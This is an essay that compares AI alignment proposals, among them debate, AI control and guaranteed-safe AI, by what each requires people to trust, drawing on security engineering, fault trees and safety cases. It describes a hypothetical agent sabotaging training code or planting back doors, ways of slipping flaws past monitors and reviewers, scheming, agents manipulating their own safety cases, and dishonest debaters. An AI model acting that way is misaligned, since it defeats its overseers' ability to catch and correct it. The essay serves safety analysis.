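# Comparing Alignment Proposals by What They Require Us to Trust

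## What is a trusted computing base?

A trusted computing base, or trusted base for short, is the set of parts of a computer system whose failure can break the system's security. These can include hardware, firmware (the low-level software built into devices) and ordinary programs. A flaw in any of them can let an attacker read a secret file or take over the machine, while flaws elsewhere can do damage but cannot defeat the security rules. Engineers therefore try to keep the trusted base small, then examine what remains as thoroughly as they can.

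Researchers who want to show that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe face a similar problem, because their evidence relies on people, models, tools and assumptions, and is worth little if those are wrong. Few researchers have compared the main AI safety proposals by what each relies on. Making that comparison requires some care with the word "trusted".

In computer security, a trusted part is one that the system relies on, so the security claim can fail if that part fails. A part is trustworthy when good evidence shows that it does what the system relies on it to do. A printer driver that runs with full control of the machine is trusted even if nobody has examined it, and it may be far from trustworthy. A well-made text editor with no power over other people's files may be trustworthy, but it is not trusted with respect to those files because their protection doesn't depend on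 it. Since the failure of any trusted part can break the security claim, designers aim to have as few trusted parts as possible.

Whether a component belongs to the trusted base also depends on the claim. A web server that checks its customers' passwords is outside the trusted base for the claim that one program on the machine cannot overwrite another, but inside it for the claim that one customer cannot read another's orders.

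### From the reference monitor to the Orange Book

The idea grew out of a problem the US Air Force faced around 1970. Computers were expensive, so the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share them. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel of specialists on the problem. Earlier defenses had mostly kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried about a legitimate user who writes and runs a hostile program. The commercial systems of the day offered little protection against such a user, and every known "tiger team", a group assigned to break into a system as a test, had succeeded. Anderson pointed out that a team's failure to find a flaw would not have shown that the system was secure.

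The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor. This is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted operations (read, write, execute) in the cells. Anderson set three conditions for any real mechanism of this kind:

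- It must be tamperproof. If a hostile program can alter the mechanism, its decisions mean nothing.
- It must check every access. If some programs bypass it, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamperproof and open to full analysis.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

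Anderson then applied these conditions to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which is a simple form of reference monitoring. But a program had to call on the operating system to read a file or print a page, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, so the hardware did not check every access. The operating system did not qualify as the checking mechanism either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for a complete analysis, and several successful break-ins had shown that it was not tamperproof.

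*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for security, two of which bear directly on the trusted base. One is economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design simple. According to *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, a simpler design is easier to test and validate. The other is least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions its job requires and so keeps more parts of the system from becoming trusted by accident.

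The US Department of Defense (1985) made the idea an official standard in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book and first published in 1983. The department used it to grade commercial systems for handling classified information, from D (minimal protection) to A1 (verified design). The book defined the trusted computing base as everything in a computer system, whether software, firmware or hardware, that works to enforce its security policy. Grace Nibaldi of the MITRE Corporation had already used the term in the title of a 1979 report.

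The department chose so broad a term because it also wanted to grade the many commercial systems that had no separate checking mechanism small enough to satisfy Anderson. A system's trusted base is therefore whatever enforces its security, which may be the entire operating system. Designers must draw the boundary so that "system elements excluded from it need not be trusted to maintain protection". When a manufacturer had added security to an existing product, the base included most of the system. Testing was then the best evidence available, but no test of something so complex is exhaustive, so the department kept such systems in its lower grades.

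In its definition, the Department of Defense also noted that the base can work only if administrators enter the right data, such as each user's clearance. Anderson had likewise noted that a reference monitor depends on reliable identification of users, locked doors, protected communication lines and working hardware.

### A file server on two operating systems

Suppose a company keeps confidential documents on a file server, a computer that stores files and sends them over a network. The company claims that nobody can read a document without permission.

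If the server runs on Linux, the claim relies on the server program and on the whole Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that runs with the processor's full privileges. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) puts that kernel at 26 million lines of code. Even at an optimistic rate of one fault per two thousand lines, it would contain about 13,000 faults. Most of the code has nothing to do with serving files, but any code that runs in the kernel can bypass the security checks. For example, an arithmetic error in one driver for wireless accessories let an attacker crash the kernel with a crafted network packet, and possibly run code with full privileges. Once loaded, that driver was part of the trusted base of every program on the machine, including a file server that didn't need it.

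The company could instead build the server on seL4, a microkernel, which keeps only the functions that need full privileges and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. It has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code (Heiser 2026, *seL4*). The file system, the network software and each device driver then run as separate programs, and the kernel stops them from interfering with one another. The wireless driver is no longer in the trusted base, but the server program and the file system still are, because they handle the documents. If the designers also encrypt every document with a key that the file system never receives, a compromised file system could lose or withhold documents but not reveal them. The file system is then outside the trusted base for the claim about secrecy, but still part of it for any claim that the documents will be available.

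The kernel's small size also made a mathematical proof practical. In 2009 researchers proved that seL4's C code behaves exactly as required by its specification, the precise statement of what counts as correct. That first proof took 11 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of code. By 2026 the proofs had grown to well over a million lines, and some of the later ones show that the specification itself protects confidentiality, integrity and availability.

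Heiser explains that size matters so much because the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work. Splitting a specification of size *n* into *k* equal modules could in theory reduce the effort from *n*² to *k*(*n*/*k*)², or *n*²/*k*. In practice, the modules' specifications would add up to more than the original, and the functions of a kernel as small as seL4 depend too closely on one another to divide cleanly.

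seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what we must still trust despite the proof: about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on Arm processors, about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, and the hardware, including the correct handling of the processor's caches. The argument about how the kernel uses its own memory depends on conditions that people worked out by hand, and the proof software cannot confirm that they thought of them all. The secrecy proof does not cover timing, and one program can sometimes infer another's secrets from how long an operation takes. Heiser adds that, as of March 2026, the verification covered only a kernel running on a single processor core, and that no proof can establish that a specification has every property its readers expect.

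For a file server, the assumption about devices probably matters most. Disk controllers and network cards commonly write to memory without going through the processor, so a misbehaving one could overwrite the kernel. The proof applies only if such devices are absent or behave properly. Someone therefore has to verify their drivers or add hardware that confines each device to its own region of memory, and that hardware becomes part of the trusted base.

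Experience with the kernel fits this list. According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, from hardware and compiler assumptions to the code that starts the kernel. This is the project's own record, but it includes defects as well as successes.

Heiser argues that the verified kernel is outside the trusted base because users need to trust only mathematics, the proof's assumptions and the hardware. By the Orange Book's definition, the kernel stays inside because it still enforces the security policy, and the proof is the evidence that it is trustworthy. The two views differ only in how they use the term, and under both the remaining risk is that one of the proof's assumptions is false.

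### How many Linux flaws would a small kernel have stopped?

Security engineers had recommended small trusted bases for decades without measuring the benefit. Biggs and colleagues tried to measure it. They took all 115 Linux flaws that a public catalog rated critical as of late 2017 and worked out what each would have done on a hypothetical operating system built on seL4 with all the functions of Linux. They assumed a flawless application that needs a network connection, stored files and a display, and an attacker who would exploit each flaw to the full. Two of them classified every flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws came with too little information to classify, which left 112.

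| Effect of moving to a small kernel | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by the small kernel alone | 33 | 29% |
| Removed only if the kernel is also verified | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to the loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but an attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| Unchanged | 5 | 4% |

On this count, 40% of the flaws would have disappeared and 96% would no longer have been critical. Moving code out of the kernel accounts for 29 of those 40 percentage points, and verifying the code that stayed there accounts for the other 11. The largest group, of 43 flaws, is the least reassuring for the company with the file server, because those flaws sit in services that the application uses. A small kernel limits how far the damage from them spreads but doesn't prevent it.

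One of the flaws that remained critical was in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needed access to an internal connection that an attacker could also use to rewrite the software that starts the phone. That software runs before the kernel, so if an attacker controls it, the assumptions of the proof no longer hold.

Several features of the study favor the small kernel. The imagined application takes precautions against the services it uses, which few existing applications do. The count removes Linux's flaws without adding any for the new code that would replace it, and Heiser is one of seL4's creators. However, the study may understate the benefit, because critical ratings favor flaws that attackers can reach over a network, and the imagined application depends on the network. Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, but that figure leaves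 out errors of judgment, and they published no rate of agreement between the two classifiers. Their paper also scores one file-system flaw inconsistently, as a loss of availability alone in the text and as a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the table of results. The percentages are therefore rough, but the overall direction would change only if a great many flaws were reclassified.

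### The compiler that hides its own flaw

People can read the code in all these examples, but Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that reading it is not enough. He described an attack through the compiler, which translates the source code people write into the binary code that machines run.

The attack exploits the fact that programmers write the C compiler in C, and so use an old version of the compiler to translate each new one. Information can pass from one version to the next without appearing in the new source code. Thompson's harmless example is the symbol `\v`, which stands for a vertical tab. At first the programmer has to state in the compiler's source that `\v` means character number 11. Once that version has been compiled, the programmer can rewrite the source so that it defines `\v` simply as `\v`. Every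 later compiler will still produce the right number, although the number no longer appears in the source.

Thompson passed on a back door in the same way. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the resulting program accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second one that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a compiler. After compiling this version once and installing the binary, he could restore the clean source, and every compiler built from it with that binary would still insert the back door. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects a user who runs untrusted code. He could have used an assembler or a processor's microcode instead of the compiler, and the lower the level, the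 harder the flaw is to detect.

A program's trusted base thus includes its compiler, the compiler that produced that compiler, and so on. Anderson had already recommended in 1972 either certifying that the compiler contains no trap doors or checking its output independently. The seL4 developers check the output, using a separate set of tools to prove that the kernel's binary code means the same as the C code in the main proof. A back door like Thompson's would make that proof fail. Users no longer have to rely on a compiler of several hundred thousand lines, but they still rely on the checking tools, the processor, and any hardware that attests to which software a machine has loaded.

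### Why a small proof checker is enough

Formal proofs suit this strategy of checking the product and ignoring the producer. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, whoever supplied the factors. Likewise, a formal proof can be checked without knowing who wrote it, because each step must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by a fixed rule of logic. A program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step does follow, so a bad proof wastes time but is not accepted. The proof can therefore come from a careless student, an enormous search program or an AI model that might be trying to deceive its users.

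The seL4 proofs use Isabelle/HOL, one of a family of proof assistants designed to minimize trusted code. Only a small core can declare a statement to be a theorem, and the much larger body of code that searches for proofs must pass every step through that core. The core resembles a reference monitor for theorems, because other code cannot forge a theorem or bypass the core, and people can study the core in full. According to seL4, a separate small tool can also recheck Isabelle/HOL's proofs. The million lines of proof therefore add almost nothing to the trusted base, because the checker would reject any invalid step. The link from C code to binary code is somewhat weaker because it also relies on two automated tools, SONOLAR and Z3, which the developers judge to offer less assurance than Isabelle/HOL.

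A proof checker confirms only that a statement follows from its assumptions, not that the assumptions are true of the physical machine or that the statement is the one people needed. An untrusted source may write the proof, but someone trusted has to read the specification and the assumptions. The seL4 developers advise anyone worried about their proof to worry about the assumptions, which are "much more likely to cause problems" than the checker.

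### Five proposals for AI systems

Five proposals aim to provide assurance for AI, meaning evidence and argument that a system is safe. Developers could use this assurance in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a stated use.

- In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides who won. Training rewards the winner, on the theory that each debater will expose the other's false statements and so help the judge reach answers that the judge could not have found alone.
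- In recursive oversight, an overseer checks the work of a stronger model with the help of AI assistants. Models that have passed one round of checking then assist in overseeing the more capable models of the next round.
- In an interpretability audit, researchers examine the computations inside a model as well as its answers. They look for signs of hidden goals, deception or dangerous knowledge, and base their verdict on what they find.
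- AI control starts from the assumption that a model may be working against its developers, and surrounds it with monitoring, restricted permissions and human review. To test these measures, a team plays the part of a hostile model and tries to cause harm without getting caught.
- Guaranteed-safe AI combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier. The verifier must produce a proof, or a proven limit on the probability of harm, showing that the AI system meets the specification in that model of the world.

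## How can trust be counted when the parts are people and trained models?

Lines of code are a fair measure of an operating system kernel, because a person can read each line and a proof can cover it. They don't apply to an engineer who reviews other people's work, and they are a poor measure of a neural network. The program that runs a large language model can be short, but the model's behavior depends on billions of parameters, which are numbers adjusted by a training process and not written by any programmer. A comparison of AI safety proposals therefore has to count parts instead of lines, and it needs a rule for which parts to include.

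### A change to the training code

One example can serve for all five proposals. A company uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools, to work on the code that trains the company's next model. The agent proposes a change that it says will load training data faster. Before accepting the change, the company wants to be able to claim it contains no deliberate flaw. Such a flaw might silently drop the examples that teach the next model to refuse dangerous requests, or leave a back door that the agent hasn't disclosed to anyone.

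The word "deliberate" makes the claim harder to establish than it looks. A line that discards data could be sabotage or a mistake, and the code would look the same either way, so someone who reads only the code has to rule out every serious flaw to rule out the deliberate ones. The alternative is to study the agent and establish what it was trying to do.

Suppose the company has some ordinary safeguards. A second AI model, the monitor, reads every change to the company's code and flags suspicious ones. An engineer also reviews every change, and either the monitor or the engineer can block it. The repository, the software that stores the code, should accept a change only if neither has objected, and should store exactly the version they saw.

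### A procedure for counting

Kang and Jackson, in *Dependability Arguments with Trusted Bases* (2010), extended the trusted base beyond computers. In their account each requirement has its own trusted base, which must guarantee it "regardless of how the components outside the trusted base behave". The parts can include human operators, business processes and physical equipment as well as programs. If *r* is a requirement, TB(*r*) is its trusted base, and OK is the set of parts that work and requirements that hold, then

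TB(*r*) ⊆ OK ⇒ *r* ∈ OK.

In words, if every part in the base works, the requirement holds, whatever the other parts do. This definition leads to a procedure that applies equally to people, models and programs:

1. State the claim, including where and for how long it should hold.
2. List the parts, including people, models, tools, data and assumptions.
3. Let each part fail in the worst way it could while the others work.
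4. Keep every part whose failure makes the claim false.

Kang and Jackson tested their definition on a system that copies a file from one computer to another. It has five parts: a file system and a transfer program on each computer, and the network between them. In their improved design, the sending program also sends a hash, a short value computed from the file's contents. The receiving program saves the file, reads it back, computes the hash again and compares the two. They first assumed that the two programs alone could guarantee that the file either arrives intact or triggers an error report.

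Kang and Jackson then used a software tool to search for a case in which both programs worked but the guarantee still failed. The tool found one in which the sender's file system supplied the wrong file. The programs copied that file faithfully and the fingerprints matched, so nothing triggered an error. Kang and Jackson therefore added the sender's file system to the trusted base.

In the next case, the network lost part of the file, and the receiver's file system then misread the damaged copy in a way that made the fingerprints match. Kang and Jackson judged this too unlikely to matter and excluded it by adding an assumption about hashes, so the receiver's file system stayed out of the trusted base. Their judgment is reasonable, but it shows that an analyst can shorten a list of trusted parts by replacing a part with an assumption, so a fair count has to include both the parts and the assumptions.

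### Fault trees and cut sets

The procedure lists no trusted parts for the code change, although the company is plainly relying on something. If only the agent misbehaves, the monitor and the engineer catch the flaw. If the agent is honest but the monitor, the engineer or the repository fails, there is no deliberate flaw to catch. No single failure makes the claim false, so the procedure has to consider combinations of failures. Engineers have a standard method for that.

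A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, the top event, and works backward to the failures that could cause it. According to Ruijters and Stoelinga's *Fault Tree Analysis*, Bell Labs introduced the method around 1960 to analyze a ballistic missile. The failures at the bottom of the tree, called basic events, can be human errors as well as broken components. Gates connect them to the top event. An AND gate's output occurs only if all its inputs occur, and an OR gate's output occurs if any input does.

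For the code change, the top event is that the company accepts a deliberate flaw. A simple tree needs four basic events:

- *A*: the agent puts a deliberate flaw in the change.
- *M*: the monitor fails to flag it.
- *E*: the engineer fails to notice it.
- *R*: the repository accepts a version that the monitor and the engineer did not approve.

The company accepts a flaw if *A* and (*R* or (*M* and *E*)). This expands to (*A* and *R*) or (*A* and *M* and *E*).

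A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if no smaller set within it would also cause the top event. The minimal cut sets here are {*A*, *R*} and {*A*, *M*, *E*}. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recommends looking first for cut sets with a single event, since these are often a system's weak links. This tree has none, which is why failing the parts one at a time never caused the top event.

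The same tree also shows which parts are enough to prevent the top event. A minimal path set is a set of parts, none of them redundant, that keeps the system safe as long as they all work. This tree has three: the agent alone, the repository with the monitor, and the repository with the engineer. Each satisfies Kang and Jackson's definition of a trusted base. One system can thus have several trusted bases for the same claim, and the company should state which one it is relying on.

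A company that refuses to rely on the agent's honesty, as in AI control, assumes *A* has already happened. The tree then reduces to *R* or (*M* and *E*). The repository is now a single point of failure, while the monitor and the engineer still back each other up. The third step of the procedure should therefore begin by failing every part that the proposal declines to trust, then fail the remaining parts one at a time, and then in combination.

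NASA warns that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst considers realistic. Jackson (2010) points out that the manufacturer's 1983 fault tree for the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ but did not include the software. The calculation therefore could not reveal the software errors that later caused the machine to give patients massive overdoses.

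### What a bare count misses

Suppose a claim needs five parts, all of which must work, and each works 95% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five work is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

If five parts are each 95% reliable and fail independently, they support the claim only about 77% of the time. Each would have to be about 99% reliable to reach 95% overall. Independence matters little here. The figure would be 75% if the parts never failed on the same occasion, and 95% if they always failed together. Independence matters much more for backups such as the monitor and the engineer. If each misses 5% of flaws independently, both miss only 0.25%, but that could rise as high as 5% if their errors are correlated, meaning they tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

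The same formula shows why fewer parts are not always better. Ten parts that are each 99.9% reliable will all work about 99% of the time, so relying on them is safer than relying on a single part that is 90% reliable. In practice, the single part often compares even worse, because nobody knows its reliability. Engineers can prove a small program correct or test it against a clear standard. If the single part is a neural network, they can observe its answers on many examples, but they cannot yet read its parameters well enough to predict what it will do on the others.

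Kang and Jackson found a similar contrast between two voting systems. In an ordinary system that scans paper ballots, a correct result depends on the check-in desk, the voters, the scanner and the election official. Scantegrity, a design that adds cryptographic checks, replaces the scanner and the official in the trusted base with a program that recounts the votes and an auditor who compares the totals. Both bases have four members, so counting members does not show how they differ. Kang and Jackson had more confidence in Scantegrity's base because anyone can write the recounting program or act as an auditor, whereas the software in most scanners was secret and researchers had shown that attackers could compromise it. But Scantegrity requires more of the voters, who have to check online that the system recorded their ballots.

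How much a claim requires of a part matters a great deal when the part is an AI model. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguished four kinds of argument:

- An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- A control argument holds that it could not do so given the restrictions around it.
- A trustworthiness argument accepts that it could, but holds that it will behave well.
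- A deference argument relies on the judgment of AI advisors whom people have found credible.

In the code example, a control argument depends on the agent being unable to write a flaw that gets past the safeguards. The company can test this by having a red team, a group that plays the attacker, train the agent to try. The test still relies on the training to bring out the agent's full ability and on the red team to think of the strategies the agent would. A trustworthiness argument depends on the agent having good intentions, which are harder to test because an agent waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave will pass the same tests as an honest one. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down the list as systems became more powerful, so the arguments would depend more on the models themselves.

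Reliability figures also depend on whether errors arise by chance or an adversary looks for them. Suppose the engineer catches 95 out of 100 flaws in a test. If flaws in real changes resemble those in the test, she will miss about one in twenty. But a hostile agent that can work out which kinds she misses can write only those, and then her 95% catch rate offers almost no protection. Attackers can seek out errors in software too, but engineers can sometimes remove a program's exploitable errors completely, as the seL4 proofs are meant to do.

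The table below applies these considerations to the parts of the code example. The entries are judgments about a typical company, not measurements.

| Part | What the claim needs from it | How far people can inspect it | How an adversary could find its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, if the company relies on it alone | Good intentions in every situation | Mostly through its behavior | Someone could tamper with its training or instructions |
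| Monitor | Enough skill to recognize a hidden flaw, and no intention of helping the agent | Mostly through its behavior | By practicing against a similar model |
| Engineer | Skill, attention and honesty | Through tests and past reviews | By learning which flaws she has missed before |
| Repository | Correct enforcement of a simple rule | Largely, by reading and testing its code | By searching its code and settings for a gap |

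### When the claim shrinks

A trusted base can also get smaller because the claim is weaker. The simplest version of the file transfer relied on all five parts to deliver the file intact. The improved version relied on three, but it guaranteed only that the file would arrive intact or the receiver would report an error. A network that loses every file satisfies that guarantee. When Kang and Jackson considered a further requirement for the same design, that an error report should always mean the transfer failed, the base again included all five parts.

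The company could narrow its own claim in the same way. If it claims only that the change contains no flaw of a kind the monitor recognizes, it no longer needs the monitor to catch unfamiliar kinds of sabotage, but those may matter most. It could also reject every change the agent proposes, which would keep out any deliberate flaw but make the agent useless. Two proposals are therefore comparable only if their claims are equally broad or the comparison states how the claims differ. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly separates direct claims of safety from claims that hold only under stated constraints.

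A narrower claim can still be the right choice. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through the case of a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its products. They examined the danger of scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. They could not justify deploying the agent as first planned. They made progress by limiting the agent to one team, adding controls, and narrowing the decision to whether the company should invest in better controls and gather evidence for a later decision about deployment.

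### How a safety case exposes assumptions

A list of trusted parts is useful only if other people can see and challenge it. Several industries use safety cases to make this possible. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition, which requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Its claims state what should be true, its arguments explain why smaller claims support larger ones, and evidence such as test results or proofs supports the smallest claims.

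Engineers often draw this structure in goal structuring notation, a kind of flow chart. Rectangles hold the claims, parallelograms hold the arguments that connect them, circles hold the evidence and ovals hold the assumptions. For the code change, part of the chart might contain the following:

- **Main claim:** No change that the company accepts from the agent this month contains a deliberate flaw.
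- **Argument:** A flaw must either get past the review or bypass it.
- **Smaller claim:** The repository accepts only approved versions. **Evidence:** A red team tried to bypass the review and failed.
- **Smaller claim:** The monitor or the engineer catches every deliberate flaw. **Evidence:** They caught all the flaws that a red team planted.
- **Assumption:** The planted flaws were at least as hard to find as any that the agent could write.

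The last line of the chart shows that the review's success against planted flaws also depends on the red team's skill, so the red team belongs on the list of trusted parts. Without the chart, a reader might take that success as proof that the review works. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim or the argument for it, such as evidence that the agent writes subtler flaws than the red team does.

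Safety cases, like fault trees, can leave things out, and reviewers may not notice. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that independent experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that a regulator consider both cases.

Barrett and colleagues found a gap of this kind in their own trial. When they compared their safety case with guidance on human employees who betray an organization, they realized they had not considered whether the agent might manipulate staff or help someone else get into the company's systems. They also warn that an agent inside a company can interfere with its own safety case, for example by manipulating the evidence or making the case too complicated to follow. In the code example, the agent might write the tests for its own change, or the summary that the engineer reads first, and these would then be as doubtful as the agent. The trial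 was an exercise without real evidence for its new controls, so we can learn more from it about how the method finds missing parts than about whether the controls would work.

Barrett and colleagues had hoped to reuse a published safety case from Google DeepMind, which claimed that scheming could not cause severe harm in any of Google's internal deployments. Google DeepMind presented this as an inability argument, but Barrett and colleagues found that it assumed good oversight inside Google and so was arguably a control argument. A customer who obtains the model would not have that oversight. The case also considered only severe harm, which they took to mean more than $1 billion in damage, and left several defeaters unanswered. The document was still unusually useful because outsiders could find these assumptions and object to them.

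Developers' general safety policies contain much less of this. In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies that 12 AI companies had published after an international summit in Seoul. One of their 65 criteria was whether a policy clearly outlines the assumptions that its assurance processes need in order to work. By assurance processes they meant measures to show that a model with dangerous abilities will not cause harm. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less:

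| Company | Score for stating assumptions |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 50% |
| Meta | 25% |
| Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI | 10% |
| Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI | 0% |

A score of 10% means that a company barely acknowledges the subject in its policy. Even Google DeepMind only recognized in its policy that assurance rests on assumptions, such as how inclined a model is to misbehave, without stating the assumptions behind particular measures. Meta earned its score by acknowledging that deception could make its test results unreliable.

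The scores involve judgment, although several researchers reviewed them and published their reasons. Stelling and colleagues read only the policies, so they gave no credit for assumptions that a company states elsewhere, as Google DeepMind did in its case on scheming. They also scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Still, the policies list few of the trusted parts that these companies' safety claims rely on, so outsiders have to infer most of them from how each safety method works.

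## What must be correct for debate to give true answers?

Researchers have already published much of the list of what debate requires us to trust, in theorems with stated assumptions and a sketch of a full safety case. There are several versions of debate, and researchers developed most of the newer ones because someone found that an older one relied on something doubtful.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. The simplest version has five steps:

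1. Two models, the debaters, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and picks the debater that gave the most useful true information.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each debater learns to maximize its chance of winning.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first debater points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins, and the judge has followed one line of argument instead of comparing every possible destination.

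One line of argument can settle a very large question if each debater always picks the strongest reply. Suppose the question is how many of the numbers below 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) are prime. One debater states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and the other debater picks out a wrong one. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and after 40 rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to check that the counts add up in each round and whether the last number is prime.

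Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debates like this can answer any question in a class called PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the solution takes an enormous amount of time. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In practice, the proposal depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they left experiments to show where this is true. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) spells out the conditions: the debaters need the right incentives and equal abilities, and one of them has to be truthful.

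The trusted base also includes the source of the evidence and the rules of the game, as a small experiment in the 2018 paper suggests. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing them. But the programs could not lie about a pixel's color, and Irving and colleagues warned that debate works only if the evidence it reveals is genuine. The liar also had to name its false digit before the game began. Without that rule, accuracy fell to 74.4%.

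Human judges are expensive, so Irving and colleagues expected a model trained to predict people's verdicts to judge most debates. They also noted that developers could stop running debates after training and use the answers from step 2. Anyone who relies on those answers is trusting that training made the model honest, because nobody is arguing the other side.

### Checking one step out of a trillion

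Cross-examination was introduced to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguity. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people in which the dishonest side could make a vague statement early on and later give it whatever meaning was convenient. For AI debaters, the paper proposed saving a copy of the model whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know what has happened in the debate since, and show the judge any inconsistency.

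Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, use a stricter form of cross-examination to work out how little a judge needs to read. They treat the question as a computation by a circuit made of simple gates. Each gate takes two bits and produces one by a fixed rule. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The debate then goes as follows:

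1. One debater, the prover, writes down the output of every gate.
2. The other, the challenger, either accepts this record or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the number of that gate, the output that the prover recorded for it, and its two inputs, and checks them against the gate's rule.

If the record shows an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 and an output of 1, the prover loses. The judge can see the mistake without knowing what the computation is for. If the prover's final answer is false, the record must contain such a mistake, because correct gates working on the correct input give the correct answer.

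For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge never has to read more than

log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify one gate, and the other three bits are the gate's output and its two inputs. For a trillion gates, log₂(10¹²) is about 39.9, so identifying a gate takes 40 bits and the judge reads 43 in all. A circuit a thousand times larger would add only 10 bits.

The judge relies on more than those 43 bits. Someone has to read them correctly, and if the disputed gate takes its input directly from the question, the judge must have the true input. The judge also needs a correct description of the circuit to know the type of gate 617,000,000,000 and which wires lead into it. The theorem assumes that everyone knows the circuit, but nobody can read a description of a trillion gates. In practice a program would have to generate the description, and people would have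 to make sure that the program matches the question. The rules must also prevent the prover from editing its record after hearing the challenge, or it could repair the disputed gate and move the mistake elsewhere.

The largest remaining part that must work correctly is the honest debater. A challenger facing a lying prover must find and report the wrong gate, while an honest prover must record every gate correctly, because one mistake lets the challenger win. The theorem meets this requirement by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. A proof checker, by contrast, finds bad steps without an opponent.

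Circuits also leave out human judgment, which many questions require. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses both this and the assumption of unlimited computing power. In its version of debate, some steps of the argument ask what a person would conclude. The debaters predict the answers, and a real person judges only the step in dispute. For example, to train a model that drafts contracts, developers would show a person a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract, however long it was. An honest debater can win with about as much work as it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

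The prover has to write out the entire argument in steps that people could have checked. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, this argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when there is a short version that the system itself can follow. Once the models are in use, no person judges the outputs, and the developers accept the first model's output unless the second model objects. If the second model stays silent for any reason, they accept the output just as they would if it had checked the work and found it correct.

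### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

When an argument is too long to write out, the debaters can explore it the way they counted the primes, splitting each claim into smaller ones and following only the disputed branch. This works if the honest debater knows which branch contains the mistake. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often keep both sides from knowing this. They called the result an obfuscated argument, in which both sides can tell that the conclusion is false but neither can feasibly find the false step.

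Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem of obfuscated arguments with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime because it has no factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. One of those statements must be false, but an opponent who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could learn to distrust this argument. They were more worried by the physics questions in their experiments, where obfuscated arguments looked much like honest ones.

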